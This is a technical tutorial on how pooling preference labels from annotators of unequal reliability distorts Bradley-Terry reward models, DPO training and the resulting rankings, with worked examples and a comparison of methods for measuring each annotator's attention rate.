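# Annotators of unequal reliability in pooled preference data

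## From comparisons to a reward and a policy

Preference data record which of two responses from a language model to the same prompt an *annotator* marked as better. Developers use these data to train chatbots for qualities that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as helpfulness or tact. An annotator can be a person or an AI system acting as a judge, and a data set usually contains choices from many annotators. Those who hurry or don't know the subject pick the worse response more often than those who read carefully and know it. Standard training methods *pool* the choices, which means they fit a single measure of quality to all of them without using the record of who made each one.

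The effect of pooling on the finished model depends on how developers use annotators' choices in training, which is usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference data and fit a *reward model*, a network that gives each response a score. Finally, they train the language model to write responses that score highly. RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, but it remains the main way annotators' preferences enter a model.

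To train InstructGPT, an early and influential case, OpenAI had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine responses per prompt, then broke the rankings into pairs and fitted one reward model to all the pairs (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Two contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The disagreements may come from close calls, carelessness or real differences of taste, and the agreement rate alone doesn't show how much each contributes. An older experiment more strongly suggests that annotators differ. When Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues picked the best of four texts in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), they agreed among themselves about 60% of the time, but with their hired labelers only 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another (guessing would give 25%). Even so, the standard approach treats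 annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues observe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026).

### Fitting the reward

The reward model assigns a number r(x, y) to each response y to a prompt x. To learn these numbers from choices, one needs an assumption about how rewards produce choices, and nearly everyone uses the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952 and also serves to rank sports teams. Each item has a positive strength, and item 1 beats item 2 with probability p₁/(p₁ + p₂). If one writes each strength as e raised to the power of a reward, the probability comes to depend only on the *reward gap* d, the difference in true reward between the two responses:

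P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(d), where d = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A gap of 0 gives a coin flip, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out the assumptions about annotators that this formula requires. Every response has a fixed true value. An annotator perceives each value with some error and picks the response that seems better. The difference between the two errors follows a standard logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one. (Normal errors give the closely related Thurstone model.) Because the distribution is standard, the spread of the errors is the same for every annotator and every prompt, which amounts to assuming that all annotators are equally reliable.

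Training then minimizes the loss −ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), averaged over the data, where y_w is the response that the annotator chose and y_l the one that the annotator rejected. It is worth working out where this leads. Suppose that annotators choose y₁ over y₂ a share p of the time, and let g be the fitted gap. The average loss on the pair is −p ln σ(g) − (1 − p) ln σ(−g), and its derivative with respect to g is σ(g) − p. The loss is therefore lowest where σ(g) = p, that is, at

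g = ln(p/(1 − p)).

This quantity is the *log-odds* of the choice, so the fit converts a frequency of choices into a difference in quality. Most pairs occur only once in the data, so the network has to estimate the frequency from similar pairs. The equation describes what a flexible enough model approaches as labels accumulate.

The choices do not determine the zero point of the reward, but this is less of a problem than the reward's scale. Adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt leaves the differences between them unchanged, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that such a shift changes neither the choice probabilities nor the best policy.

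### Precision and temperature

Annotators may be more or less noisy than the standard curve implies. To allow for this, one multiplies the gap by a factor γ, the *precision*:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(γd).

An annotator with very high precision almost always picks the better response, and one with precision 0 picks either response with equal probability. Many authors use the inverse, 1/γ, and call it the *noise temperature*. It is the spread of the annotator's errors, so a higher temperature means noisier labels.

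Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) give an example in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. At temperature 1, an annotator labels a certain pair of responses correctly 90% of the time. The odds are 9 to 1, so a Bradley-Terry fit puts the gap between the responses at ln 9, or 2.20. Doubling the temperature halves the log-odds to 1.10, or odds of 3 to 1, so the annotator is right only 75% of the time. Someone who fits the ordinary model to the second set of labels will conclude that the two responses are half as far apart in quality, although neither response has changed.

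More labels from the same annotator would not reveal the mistake, because choices depend on γ and d only through their product. A large gap with noisy labels can look the same as a small gap with clean ones. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) states that when a reward is a weighted sum of features, multiplying the weights and the temperature by the same constant does not change any choice probability. The paper removes this ambiguity by requiring the weights to be non-negative and sum to one, while ordinary reward modeling sets γ to 1, which makes the annotator's own noise the unit of reward.

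### From the reward to a policy

A *policy* π(y|x) is the language model regarded as a set of probabilities over responses. The last step of RLHF looks for the policy that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − λ·KL(π‖π_ref).

Here π_ref is the *reference policy*, the model before preference training. The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from it, as the average of ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses the new policy generates. The *KL coefficient* λ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. The objective includes the penalty because the reward model is accurate only for responses like those in its training data, and because the policy may otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

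This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues derive as follows. For a given prompt, let Z(x) be the sum of π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/λ) over all responses, and define π* as that same product divided by Z(x), so that its probabilities add up to one. The objective then rearranges into −λ·KL(π‖π*) + λ ln Z(x). The second term does not depend on π. The first is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore

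π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/λ).

Training multiplies the odds between any two responses by exp(g/λ), where g is the gap between them in the developer's fitted reward and λ is the KL coefficient. Only the ratio of reward to λ matters, so doubling the reward has the same effect as halving λ. This also follows from the objective, since 2r − λ·KL is twice r − (λ/2)·KL and the same policy maximizes both.

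To complete the 90% example, suppose the reference policy is equally likely to write either response.

| Noise temperature | Correct labels | Fitted gap | Better response's share, λ = 1 | Better response's share, λ = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 2.20 | 90% | 98.8% |
| 2 | 75% | 1.10 | 75% | 90% |

(The shares refer to the two responses alone.) With noisier labels and the same λ, the policy moves less, but halving λ gives exactly the policy that the cleaner labels would have produced with the original λ. A developer with one annotator, or with many annotators of identical precision, has little reason to know the noise level. It only sets the unit in which the reward is measured, and anyone who tunes λ by looking at the resulting models compensates for it without noticing.

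Some common practices automatically compensate when noise shrinks every reward gap by the same factor. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their fitted reward to have mean 0 and variance 1, which cancels any factor that all the gaps share. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) treats division by the standard deviation as a rescaling of the KL coefficient. In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues also adjusted this coefficient during training, raising it when the divergence was above a target and lowering it when the divergence was below. If noise has halved every gap, this adjustment should lead to half the coefficient and, at the optimum, the same policy.

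Noise that is equal for all annotators preserves the ordering and proportions of the fitted rewards given enough labels, but it makes each label less informative. For the pair in the example, a Fisher information calculation with the temperature known implies that estimating the true gap equally well takes about 1.9 times as many labels at temperature 2. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues saw a similar effect in a small simulated gridworld, where they used preferences to correct a faulty hand-written reward. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 made no difference, but doubling it made the result worse.

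Many papers, including one by Rafailov and colleagues, use β for the quantity called λ here. Halpern and colleagues instead use β for 1/λ, so a larger β means a weaker penalty.

### Training without a separate reward model

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same optimum without fitting a reward model first. The idea is to solve the formula for the best policy for the reward:

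r(x, y) = λ ln(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + λ ln Z(x).

The awkward term Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it drops out of the gap, which becomes λΔ, where

Δ = ln(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − ln(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)).

Putting this gap into the Bradley-Terry model with precision γ gives a choice probability of σ(γλΔ), and hence the loss

−ln σ(βΔ), with β = γλ.

The policy now replaces the reward model, and one minimizes this loss directly on the comparisons. The original paper sets γ to 1, so its β is the KL coefficient. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) instead writes β as λ divided by the noise scale. The labels can determine only this ratio, so a developer who tries several values of β cannot tell whether the best one reflects the right penalty or the right guess about the annotators' noise. In the running example, labels at temperature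 2 require β = ½ if the intended λ is 1. Δ is then 2.20, the same as for the cleaner labels with β = 1.

That equivalence holds at the optimum, and a real training run may stop well short of it. Kruzhilov notes that β also multiplies the gradient, so a small β slows learning as well as loosening the penalty. He trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a public preference data set with plain gradient descent and a fixed learning rate. The final divergence from the reference policy was 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01, but at the smallest values of β the model hardly moved. Tuning β absorbs a common noise level as long as one also adjusts the learning rate, though adaptive optimizers hide part of the problem.

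Everything so far assumes a single unit of noise. Even work that models disagreement between annotators often makes this assumption. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), each annotator has a separate scale of values, but all share one temperature. Suppose instead that the two rows of the table describe two prompts in the same data set, one with careful annotators and the other with careless ones. The true gaps are equal, but λ = 1 leaves the second prompt at 75%, while λ = ½ raises it to 90% but also raises the first to 98.8%. What happens to the reward and the policy when the unit differs between annotators or prompts, so that no single λ can correct for the difference?

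## What pooling does to the learned reward

Suppose that all annotators judge by the same true reward but that each has a separate precision. Annotator k picks the better of two responses with probability σ(γ_k d). If annotator k supplies a share w_k of the labels, and the developer hands out pairs at random, then the pool as a whole picks the better response with probability

P(d) = Σ w_k σ(γ_k d).

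*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies the same kind of average for annotators who differ in their values. Differences in precision are a special case, because precision only scales an annotator's reward gaps.

An average of logistic curves with different precisions is not a logistic curve, but a Bradley-Terry fit treats it as one. If the model were fitted to only one pair, the fitted gap would therefore be the log-odds of the pooled curve, L(d) = ln(P(d)/(1 − P(d))).

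When the gap d is small, σ(z) is close to ½ + z/4, so P(d) is close to ½ + γ̄d/4, where γ̄ = Σ w_k γ_k is the average precision. Near ½, the log-odds are about four times the distance from ½, so L(d) ≈ γ̄d, which is approximately what a single annotator with precision γ̄ would give.

When the gap d is large, the pool's error rate, 1 − P(d), is roughly Σ w_k e^(−γ_k d). The term with the lowest precision shrinks most slowly, so the least precise annotators eventually make nearly all the mistakes. If they supply a share w_min of the labels, L(d) approaches γ_min d + ln(1/w_min), and its slope approaches γ_min, the lowest precision in the pool. The slope can fall below γ_min before rising back toward it. In a pool with half the labels at precision 10 and half at precision 1, the slope is about 0.85 at a gap of 1 and then rises toward 1.

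If some annotators choose at random (precision 0), the curve flattens completely as d grows. When they supply a share w₀ of the labels, P(d) cannot exceed 1 − w₀/2 and the log-odds cannot exceed ln((2 − w₀)/w₀). Even a 10% share caps the log-odds at ln 19, or about 2.94.

As a running example, suppose half the labels come from annotators with precision 2 and half from annotators who choose at random (precision 0). The average precision is 1, so a developer might expect the log-odds to equal the true gap.

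| True gap | Pool picks the better response | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61.6% | 0.47 |
| 1 | 69.0% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 74.1% | 1.05 |
| 3 | 74.9% | 1.09 |
| no limit | 75% | ln 3 = 1.10 |

The first row is nearly right. By the third, the pool has almost no way of expressing that one gap is larger than another.

### Gaps that do not add up

In one example, three responses to a prompt have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2. A reward model gives each response one number, so the fitted gap between the worst and best responses must equal the sum of the two gaps between adjacent responses. The pooled labels imply a gap of 0.80 for each adjacent pair, or 1.60 in total, but a gap of only 1.05 between the worst and best. No Bradley-Terry reward can therefore fit all three pairs, however many labels the developer collects.

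This happens in every pool that contains two different precisions (as long as none is negative): L(a + b) is always smaller than L(a) + L(b) for positive gaps a and b. To see why, measure each annotator's success on a pair by 2p − 1, where p is the chance of picking the better response. For a Bradley-Terry annotator this equals tanh(γd/2). If an annotator scores x on the first step and y on the second, the addition formula for tanh gives a score of (x + y)/(1 + xy) on the whole distance. Additivity would require the pool's average scores to obey the same formula. But more precise annotators have both a higher x and a higher y, and the formula curves downward along any line on which x and y rise together. The average of its values is therefore less than its value at the averages. (With more than two precisions, one merges neighboring ones two at a time.)

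*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* states the general condition. A scalar reward can reproduce the choices only if, for any three responses, the log-odds of the first over the second, the second over the third and the third over the first sum to zero. The paper also proves a lower bound on the excess loss when they don't, and this bound grows with the square of the sum. It mainly addresses majority cycles, in which annotators with different values collectively prefer y₁ to y₂, y₂ to y₃ and y₃ to y₁. In the running example, unequal noise alone makes the sum 0.55, even though every majority is correct and all annotators share one reward.

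What does the fit do when it cannot match every pair? For a single pair, the derivative of the loss was σ(g) − p. With several responses, the derivative for response y adds up one such term for each opponent z. If the data contain all pairs equally often, the loss is lowest where

Σ_z σ(r̂(y) − r̂(z)) = Σ_z P(y beats z)

for every response y, with r̂ the fitted reward. In words, the fit matches each response's average win rate and lets the individual pairs fall where they may. Halpern and colleagues trace this identity to Zermelo, who had it before Bradley and Terry did.

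In the example, symmetry makes the two fitted steps equal. If each step is g, the equation for the best response is σ(g) + σ(2g) = 0.690 + 0.741, which gives g = 0.63.

| Pair (true rewards) | Pool's choices | Fitted gap | Choices the fit predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 2 | 69.0% | 0.63 | 65.2% |
| 0 and 2 | 74.1% | 1.26 | 77.9% |

The best response wins 71.6% of its comparisons in both the data and the fitted model's predictions, but every individual prediction is off by almost four percentage points. The average loss is 0.607 per label, compared with 0.603 for someone who knew the true choice probabilities. A developer watching the training loss would probably not notice such a small difference.

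The fitted gap between two responses now also depends on which other responses are in the data. If annotators compare only two responses, with rewards 0 and 1, the fitted gap is 0.80. Adding a third response with reward 2 reduces that gap to 0.63, and giving the third response reward 4 instead reduces it to 0.57. With rewards 0, 1 and 4, the fitted gap between the second and third responses is 0.83, which is about 1.5 times the gap between the first and second, although the true ratio is 3.

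If choices really followed one Bradley-Terry model, then given enough labels, adding a third response would not change the gap between the fitted rewards of the first two. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that when annotators differ in their rewards, adding a near-copy of an existing response can noticeably change the fitted rewards of the others. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so the gaps between fitted rewards may partly reflect how often each answer happened to appear among the candidates.

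### Why random assignment preserves the order

The learned reward spaces the responses unreliably, but it preserves their order under precise conditions. The proof uses an eighteenth-century voting rule named after Jean-Charles de Borda. A response's *Borda score* here is its average win rate, meaning the probability that it beats a randomly drawn opponent.

In the matching equation, a response's Borda score equals the average of σ(r̂(y) − r̂(z)) over opponents z. With the fitted rewards fixed, let f(t) be the average of σ(t − r̂(z)). Every term rises with t, so f does too. Each response's Borda score is f applied to its fitted reward, so a response has a higher fitted reward exactly when it has a higher Borda score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, brought this result to RLHF. Many developers add a penalty on large rewards to keep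 them finite when one response wins every time. Procaccia and colleagues show that this only adds a term proportional to r̂(y) to the fitted side of the equation. That term also rises with the reward, so the order stays the same.

The Borda scores are in the right order if the developer assigns annotators to pairs at random. Let y be truly better than y′, and pick any opponent z. Every annotator with positive precision chooses y over z more often than y′ over z, and coin-flippers choose both equally often. Random assignment means the same mix of annotators judges both comparisons, so the pool also chooses y over z more often than y′ over z. Since this holds for every opponent, y has the higher Borda score and hence the higher fitted reward. The same argument works if annotators' rewards differ in how much better one response is than another, provided that they rank the responses in the same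 order and that each makes fewer mistakes as the gap widens.

According to Siththaranjan and colleagues, the order also survives if the errors on different responses are independent and have the same distribution. A pool of unequal annotators doesn't quite meet this condition, because a careless annotator is likely to misjudge both responses badly, but the argument above covers that case.

One simulation shows how noise that depends on the response can distort the learned reward. Responses have average values between 0 and 1. Annotators see the true value of any response below 0.8, but for a response with value a above 0.8, they see either 2a or 0, each half the time. The fitted rewards closely matched the Borda scores rather than the average values. Calculating the Borda scores for this design puts a response that averages 0.9 level with one that averages 0.4. Randomly assigning annotators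 doesn't prevent this, because the noise depends on the response, whichever annotator judges it.

A Bradley-Terry fit to pooled labels can misorder items even when each annotator is right more often than wrong on every pair. Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity*, simulated two groups of items, with every item in the upper group better than every item in the lower. Annotators chose correctly 75–85% of the time within a group but only 65–75% across groups, as might happen if unlike things are harder to compare. With 500 items, the Bradley-Terry fit put 5.4% of pairs in the wrong order. A method that looks for the ranking with the fewest conflicting choices, without assuming a particular model of how lopsided those choices are, got only 0.3% wrong. Only part of the 5.4% is sampling error. The best item of the lower group wins about 55%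 of its comparisons and the worst item of the upper group about 45%, so the fit reverses their order. By the same calculation, about 2.8% of all pairs would stay reversed with unlimited labels. However, on data that did follow a Bradley-Terry model, the alternative method misordered 3.0% of pairs, against 1.75% for the ordinary fit.

Real data give some support to the idea that pooling does little harm to the order of items. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, used about 250,000 judgments from 4,091 crowdworkers, who saw photographs of two people and picked the older one. The pooled fit ordered 79.0% of pairs correctly, and the best of the methods that estimate each worker's reliability ordered 79.2% correctly. However, the data set's organizers had already removed workers who failed on easy pairs. On a smaller set of about 12,000 judgments of how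 hard texts are to read, the figures were 68.0% and 70.0%. When the researchers added enough artificial spammers to the photograph data to make up 44% of the workers, the pooled fit lost considerably more accuracy than most of the methods that model reliability. These measures all concern the order of the items, so they cannot show whether pooling distorted the spacing between them.

Some of the spammers deliberately chose the worse item. These workers have negative precision and do more damage than workers who choose at random. In one set of simulations, Shejole and colleagues drew each worker's precision uniformly between −1 and 1, and the pooled fit did poorly no matter how many labels it had. Since σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1, a worker with precision γ and one with precision −γ cancel exactly. In a large pool of this kind, the pooled probability P(d) of choosing the better item is therefore close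 to ½ for every gap d, so pooling discards nearly all the information before the fit begins.

### How the order fails

The link to Borda scores also depends on which pairs the annotators see. Halpern and colleagues assume that the developer draws both responses in a pair independently from one distribution, while Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that all pairs are equally likely. Without such a condition, different responses are compared with different alternatives. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) points out that the two rankings can then differ even if the Bradley-Terry model is correct.

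In that situation, the Bradley-Terry fit is usually more trustworthy. Zhang and Chen simulated annotators who each ranked three to five items, mostly from the same half of the overall ranking. The choices followed the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. Ordering 500 items by raw win rate got 36% of pairs wrong, because a mediocre item wins often when it is compared only with weak ones. The likelihood fit, which accounts for the strength of the items being compared, got 1.2% wrong.

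That correction relies on gaps adding up, and unequal noise breaks this property. Suppose the pool is again half precision 2 and half coin-flippers, assigned at random, and annotators compare a response with true reward 3 only with one of reward 0. Its fitted advantage is 1.09. Suppose they also compare a response with reward 2 only with one of reward 1, which they compare in turn with the response of reward 0. Each step contributes 0.80, so the response with reward 2 ends up at 1.60, ahead of the one with reward 3. A single comparison in this pool can never contribute more than 1.10, but a chain of short steps has no such limit. For annotators who differ in values, Gölz and colleagues also find that correlated pairs can make RLHF lose much more average satisfaction, with no bound that depends only on the noise level.

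Uneven assignment of annotators can reverse the order in a simpler way, even when additivity holds. Suppose responses A, B and R have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Annotators with precision 0.5 compare A with R, annotators with precision 2 compare B with R, and nobody compares A with B.

| Pair | True gap | Precision | Better response chosen | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and R | 2 | 0.5 | 73% | 1 |
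| B and R | 1 | 2 | 88% | 2 |

The fit sets R to 0, A to 1 and B to 2, so it ranks the second-best response highest. A similar error could occur if R is the current model's answer and a developer tests two candidate models against it in separate rounds, with different contractors. Because the fit matches both choice frequencies perfectly, measuring goodness of fit can't reveal the mistake, and more labels of the same kind only make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

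Direct comparisons between A and B would help if there were enough of them. Suppose equal numbers of the two kinds of annotator judge this pair and together choose A 75% of the time. Solving the matching equations with this pair included shows that B stays ahead until the number of direct comparisons reaches about 30% of the number of labels on each of the other pairs. With 100 labels for A against R, 100 for B against R and 20 for A against B, the fitted reward is still higher for B, even though annotators chose A in 15 of the 20 direct comparisons.

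### Neural reward models

So far, each response has had its own reward, which could take any value. A neural reward model cannot work that way because, as Sun and colleagues note, N responses typically come with only N/2 comparisons. It computes every reward from features of the text, using parameters shared across all prompts, so a label on one prompt affects the rewards on others.

As a result, the reversal of A and B no longer needs a common opponent. For example, a reward might be a weighted sum of accuracy and tone, with true weights 2 and 1. On technical prompts, the two responses differ by one unit of accuracy, and annotators with precision 0.5 judge them. On social prompts, they differ by one unit of tone, and annotators with precision 2 judge them. The log-odds are 1 and 2, so the fit gives accuracy a weight of 1 and tone a weight of 2. On a new prompt where one response is more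 accurate and the other is better in tone by the same amount, the reward model scores the second higher, although the first has the higher true reward. The learned weights are wrong even though no response appeared in two comparisons, because more careful annotators happened to judge tone.

A more flexible network may avoid this error by learning a separate scale for each kind of prompt. It then ranks the responses to each prompt correctly but stretches the gaps between their rewards where the annotators were careful and shrinks them where they were not. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to get the order right, since any increasing transformation of the true reward selects the same best response. That is true for picking the best of several candidates, but a policy trained with a KL penalty also responds to the size of the gaps.

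Shared parameters also weaken the guarantee that random assignment gave. Suppose the running pool judges responses whose true reward is the sum of two features, each with weight 1. In some training pairs the responses differ by 4 units of the first feature, and in the rest by 1 unit of the second. The log-odds are 1.10 and 0.80, so the fitted weights are 0.27 and 0.80. If response A is then 2 units better than response B on the first feature and 1 unit worse on the second, A's true advantage is 1 and the pool would choose it 69% of the time, but its fitted advantage is −0.25. This error occurs even though every annotator had the same chance of seeing every pair and the fit reproduces all the training frequencies exactly. It arises because the training pairs mostly had large differences in the first feature, where the pooled curve is flat.

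A reward with shared parameters can misrank even pairs on which all annotators agree. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that a linear reward fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss can rank one response above another even when every annotator prefers the second. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain how with an example that has a single, error-free annotator. Each of three responses has two features, with a at (1, 0), b at (0, 0) and c very close to b at (−δ, δ). The annotator cares mainly about the second feature and ranks them a, c, b. The example also limits the overall size of the reward's weights. Two of the three comparisons involve a, which is far from the others along the first feature, so the loss is lowest when almost all the weight is on that feature, which ranks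 b above c. When several annotators contradict each other, no explicit limit is needed, because large weights already raise the loss on the contradictory labels.

Hollender and Kraiczy show that unanimity can still fail when the linear reward is replaced with a polynomial of any fixed degree or a network with one hidden layer and bounded parameters. Unanimity does hold for linear rewards, under some further assumptions, if the differences between compared responses all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. Ordinary preference data are far from meeting these conditions, although a developer who chooses which pairs to label could bring them closer.

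*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* splits the excess loss exactly into two parts. The first comes from responses that the features don't distinguish, and it shrinks as the features become more detailed. The second comes from choices that no scalar reward can reproduce. It tends to grow with more detailed features, because a model that distinguishes more responses has more triples of responses whose reward gaps must add up. In experiments on joke ratings, sushi preferences and chatbot comparisons, the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. Those experiments concern differences in taste, but the second part depends only on the pooled choice probabilities, so unequal noise also contributes to it.

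## Measuring how reliable each annotator is

The damage from pooling depends on how much annotators differ in reliability, and ordinary preference data contain little information about that. Most pairs receive a single label, so a careless choice can't be caught by comparing it with another label. When two people label the same pair and disagree, the disagreement doesn't show who was careless, if anyone. A developer who wants to know how reliable an annotator is therefore has to collect extra labels, usually by showing the annotator some items twice, having an expert label some of the same items, or mixing in questions with known answers.

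Comparing these options requires a model of carelessness. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, assume that an annotator judges a share η of items with care and flips a coin on the rest. If a careful annotator would choose y₁ with probability p, this annotator chooses it with probability

ηp + (1 − η)/2 = ½ + η(p − ½).

The checks are meant to estimate η, the *attention rate*. Each annotator has one value of η for all items, so the model doesn't describe someone who reads short responses closely and guesses on long ones. The next section compares this model with other models of noise.

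### Repeated items

To check an annotator against themselves, the developer picks some of their items at random, shows them again later and counts how often the two labels match. Someone who flips coins will match half the time. Careful annotators also change their minds now and then, and Liu, Wang and colleagues describe how often with a parameter δ: on an item judged with care, the two labels differ with probability δ/2. The overall match rate is then

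η(1 − δ/2) + (1 − η)/2 = ½ + η(1 − δ)/2.

For example, an annotator with η = 0.8 and δ = 0.1 should match 86% of the time. If the observed match rate is A, the estimate of η is (2A − 1)/(1 − δ). The Fisher information in the same paper implies that the standard error of this estimate with n repeats is √(1 − c²η²)/(c√n), where c = 1 − δ. In the example, 100 repeats give a standard error of about 0.08.

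Repeating items adds little to the cost of labeling. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper arguing that RLHF data may not reflect genuine preferences, suggests repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that people don't simply recall their answer. In the paper's sample budget, five annotators label 2,000 items each at 50 cents a label. Repeating 5% of the items, or 100 per person, adds $250 to the $5,000 total. The paper recommends a minimum of 15–20 repeats per person, but with 20 repeats the standard error in the example above is 0.17. That is precise enough to catch someone who guesses on most items, but not to distinguish an attention rate of 0.8 from one of 0.9.

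The estimate also depends on δ, which the developer cannot work out from the match rate because it gives only the product η(1 − δ). If the true δ is 0.3 and the developer assumes 0.1, an annotator with η = 0.8 will appear to have η = 0.62, however many items the developer repeats. Liu, Wang and colleagues argue that δ should be small, but they did not measure it in people. They used 0.02 in their main calculations about annotators' pay and values up to 0.20 as a check. If all annotators share the same true δ, comparisons between them are more reliable than the absolute numbers, because a wrong δ scales every estimate by the same factor.

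The size of δ depends on why careful people disagree. Liu, Wang and colleagues treat p as the share of the population that prefers y₁, so an item can split the public evenly while each person has a firm opinion about it. If opinions are firm in this way, δ is near zero and repeats work well even on contested items. If careful choices instead vary because of the random errors behind the Bradley-Terry model, and these errors are drawn anew for each label, two careful labels from the same person match with probability p² + (1 − p)², so 1 − δ = 4(p − ½)². On items that careful people decide 75 to 25, δ would be 0.75, and a perfectly attentive annotator would contradict themselves on three items in eight.

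The formula also assumes that an annotator who reads an item carefully the first time does so the second time. If attention instead varies independently between the two readings, both labels are careful only with probability η², and the match rate becomes ½ + η²(1 − δ)/2. The usual estimate would then be 0.64 for an annotator whose attention rate is 0.8, and the developer would have to take the square root to correct it. The developer can't tell from pairs of labels which assumption is right.

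The main weakness of repeating comparisons is that people can be consistent without being careful. An annotator who always picks the response on the left will give the same answer every time, unless the developer swaps the two responses before showing them again. Swapping doesn't help with someone who always picks the longer response. Repeats also don't expose a spammer who deliberately chooses the worse item, because that person may be as consistent as the best annotator in the pool.

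### Agreement with an expert

An expert's labels can catch these consistent mistakes. Suppose that the expert chooses y₁ with probability p_e. The annotator and the expert agree if both choose y₁ or both choose y₂, and adding the two probabilities gives ½ + 2η(p − ½)(p_e − ½). Averaged over items, the agreement rate is

(1 + c̄η)/2, where c̄ is the average of 4(p − ½)(p_e − ½).

The coefficient c̄ is large when the items are clear-cut and the two people, judging carefully, favor the same response. If each would choose that response 90% of the time, c̄ is 0.64. At 75%, it is 0.25. It is negative if they mostly favor opposite responses.

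The standard error has the same form as before, with c̄ in place of 1 − δ. Suppose c̄ is 0.3, as it would be if the annotator and the expert both favored the same response and each would choose it about 77% of the time. An annotator with η = 0.8 then agrees with the expert on 62% of items, compared with 50% for someone choosing at random and 65% for someone with perfect attention. With 100 checked items, the standard error on η is about 0.32, about four times as large as for 100 repeats with δ = 0.1. Matching the precision of those repeats would take nearly 1,800 expert labels.

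The advantage of repeats depends on δ being small, though. Liu, Wang and colleagues state the general condition that repeats are more informative when 1 − δ exceeds c̄. If careful people's errors are new each time and the expert is as discerning as the annotator, then 1 − δ and c̄ both equal the average of 4(p − ½)², and the two methods are equally precise.

They also asked how many expert checks a company would need on real data to distinguish annotators with perfect attention from those whose attention rate is below some threshold, such as 0.8 or 0.9. A test can pass a careless annotator or fail a careful one, and for any test the probabilities of these two errors add up to at least ½·exp(−nD), where n is the number of checked items and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the labels that the two kinds of annotator would produce. The researchers evaluated this bound on four preference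 data sets, taking p from calibrated reward models or from quality scores given by people or GPT-4. On PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, it took roughly 100 to 500 items to bring the bound down to a reasonable level. On Skywork's data, which contain mostly clear preferences, it took far fewer.

A simplified case shows why clarity matters so much. Suppose careful people split 75 to 25 on every item. An annotator with an attention rate of 1 then gives the more popular label 75% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.8 gives it 70% of the time. The bound for telling them apart falls below 10% only after about 250 items. If careful people split 99 to 1 on every item, the two figures are 99% and 89%, and about 10 items are enough. Many real items are closer to the first kind. One of the HelpSteer examples consists of two similar essays on the history of the bed, and a careful reader might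 prefer either.

The figure of 100 to 500 is optimistic because the bound allows for a test that uses the exact value of p for every item, which a real expert doesn't know. Liu, Wang and colleagues consider even this much expert labeling too expensive. If an annotator produces 1,000 labels a week and the company assesses everyone weekly, an expert would have to label several hundred of each annotator's items, and the company might as well pay the expert to do the annotation.

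Expert checks also cannot distinguish carelessness from a low c̄. Two annotators with the same attention rate η agree (1 + c̄η²)/2 of the time, so the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors implies only that c̄η² is about 0.45. This could mean perfect attention and c̄ = 0.45, or an attention rate of 0.8 and c̄ = 0.71. An annotator whose tastes differ from the expert's will also look careless (discussed in a later section).

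### Questions with known answers

One way to raise c̄ is to check annotators only on items with obvious answers. If every careful person would give the same answer, c̄ is 1, and an annotator with attention rate η is right with probability (1 + η)/2. With η = 0.8 and 100 questions, the standard error of the estimated η is 0.06. Survey researchers and crowdsourcing companies have long used such *golden questions*. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) adapts them to preference data.

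| Check, with η = 0.8 | Expected agreement | Standard error, 100 items | Items for a standard error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats, δ = 0.1 | 86% | 0.08 | about 240 |
| Expert, c̄ = 0.3 | 62% | 0.32 | about 4,200 |
| Known answers | 90% | 0.06 | about 145 |

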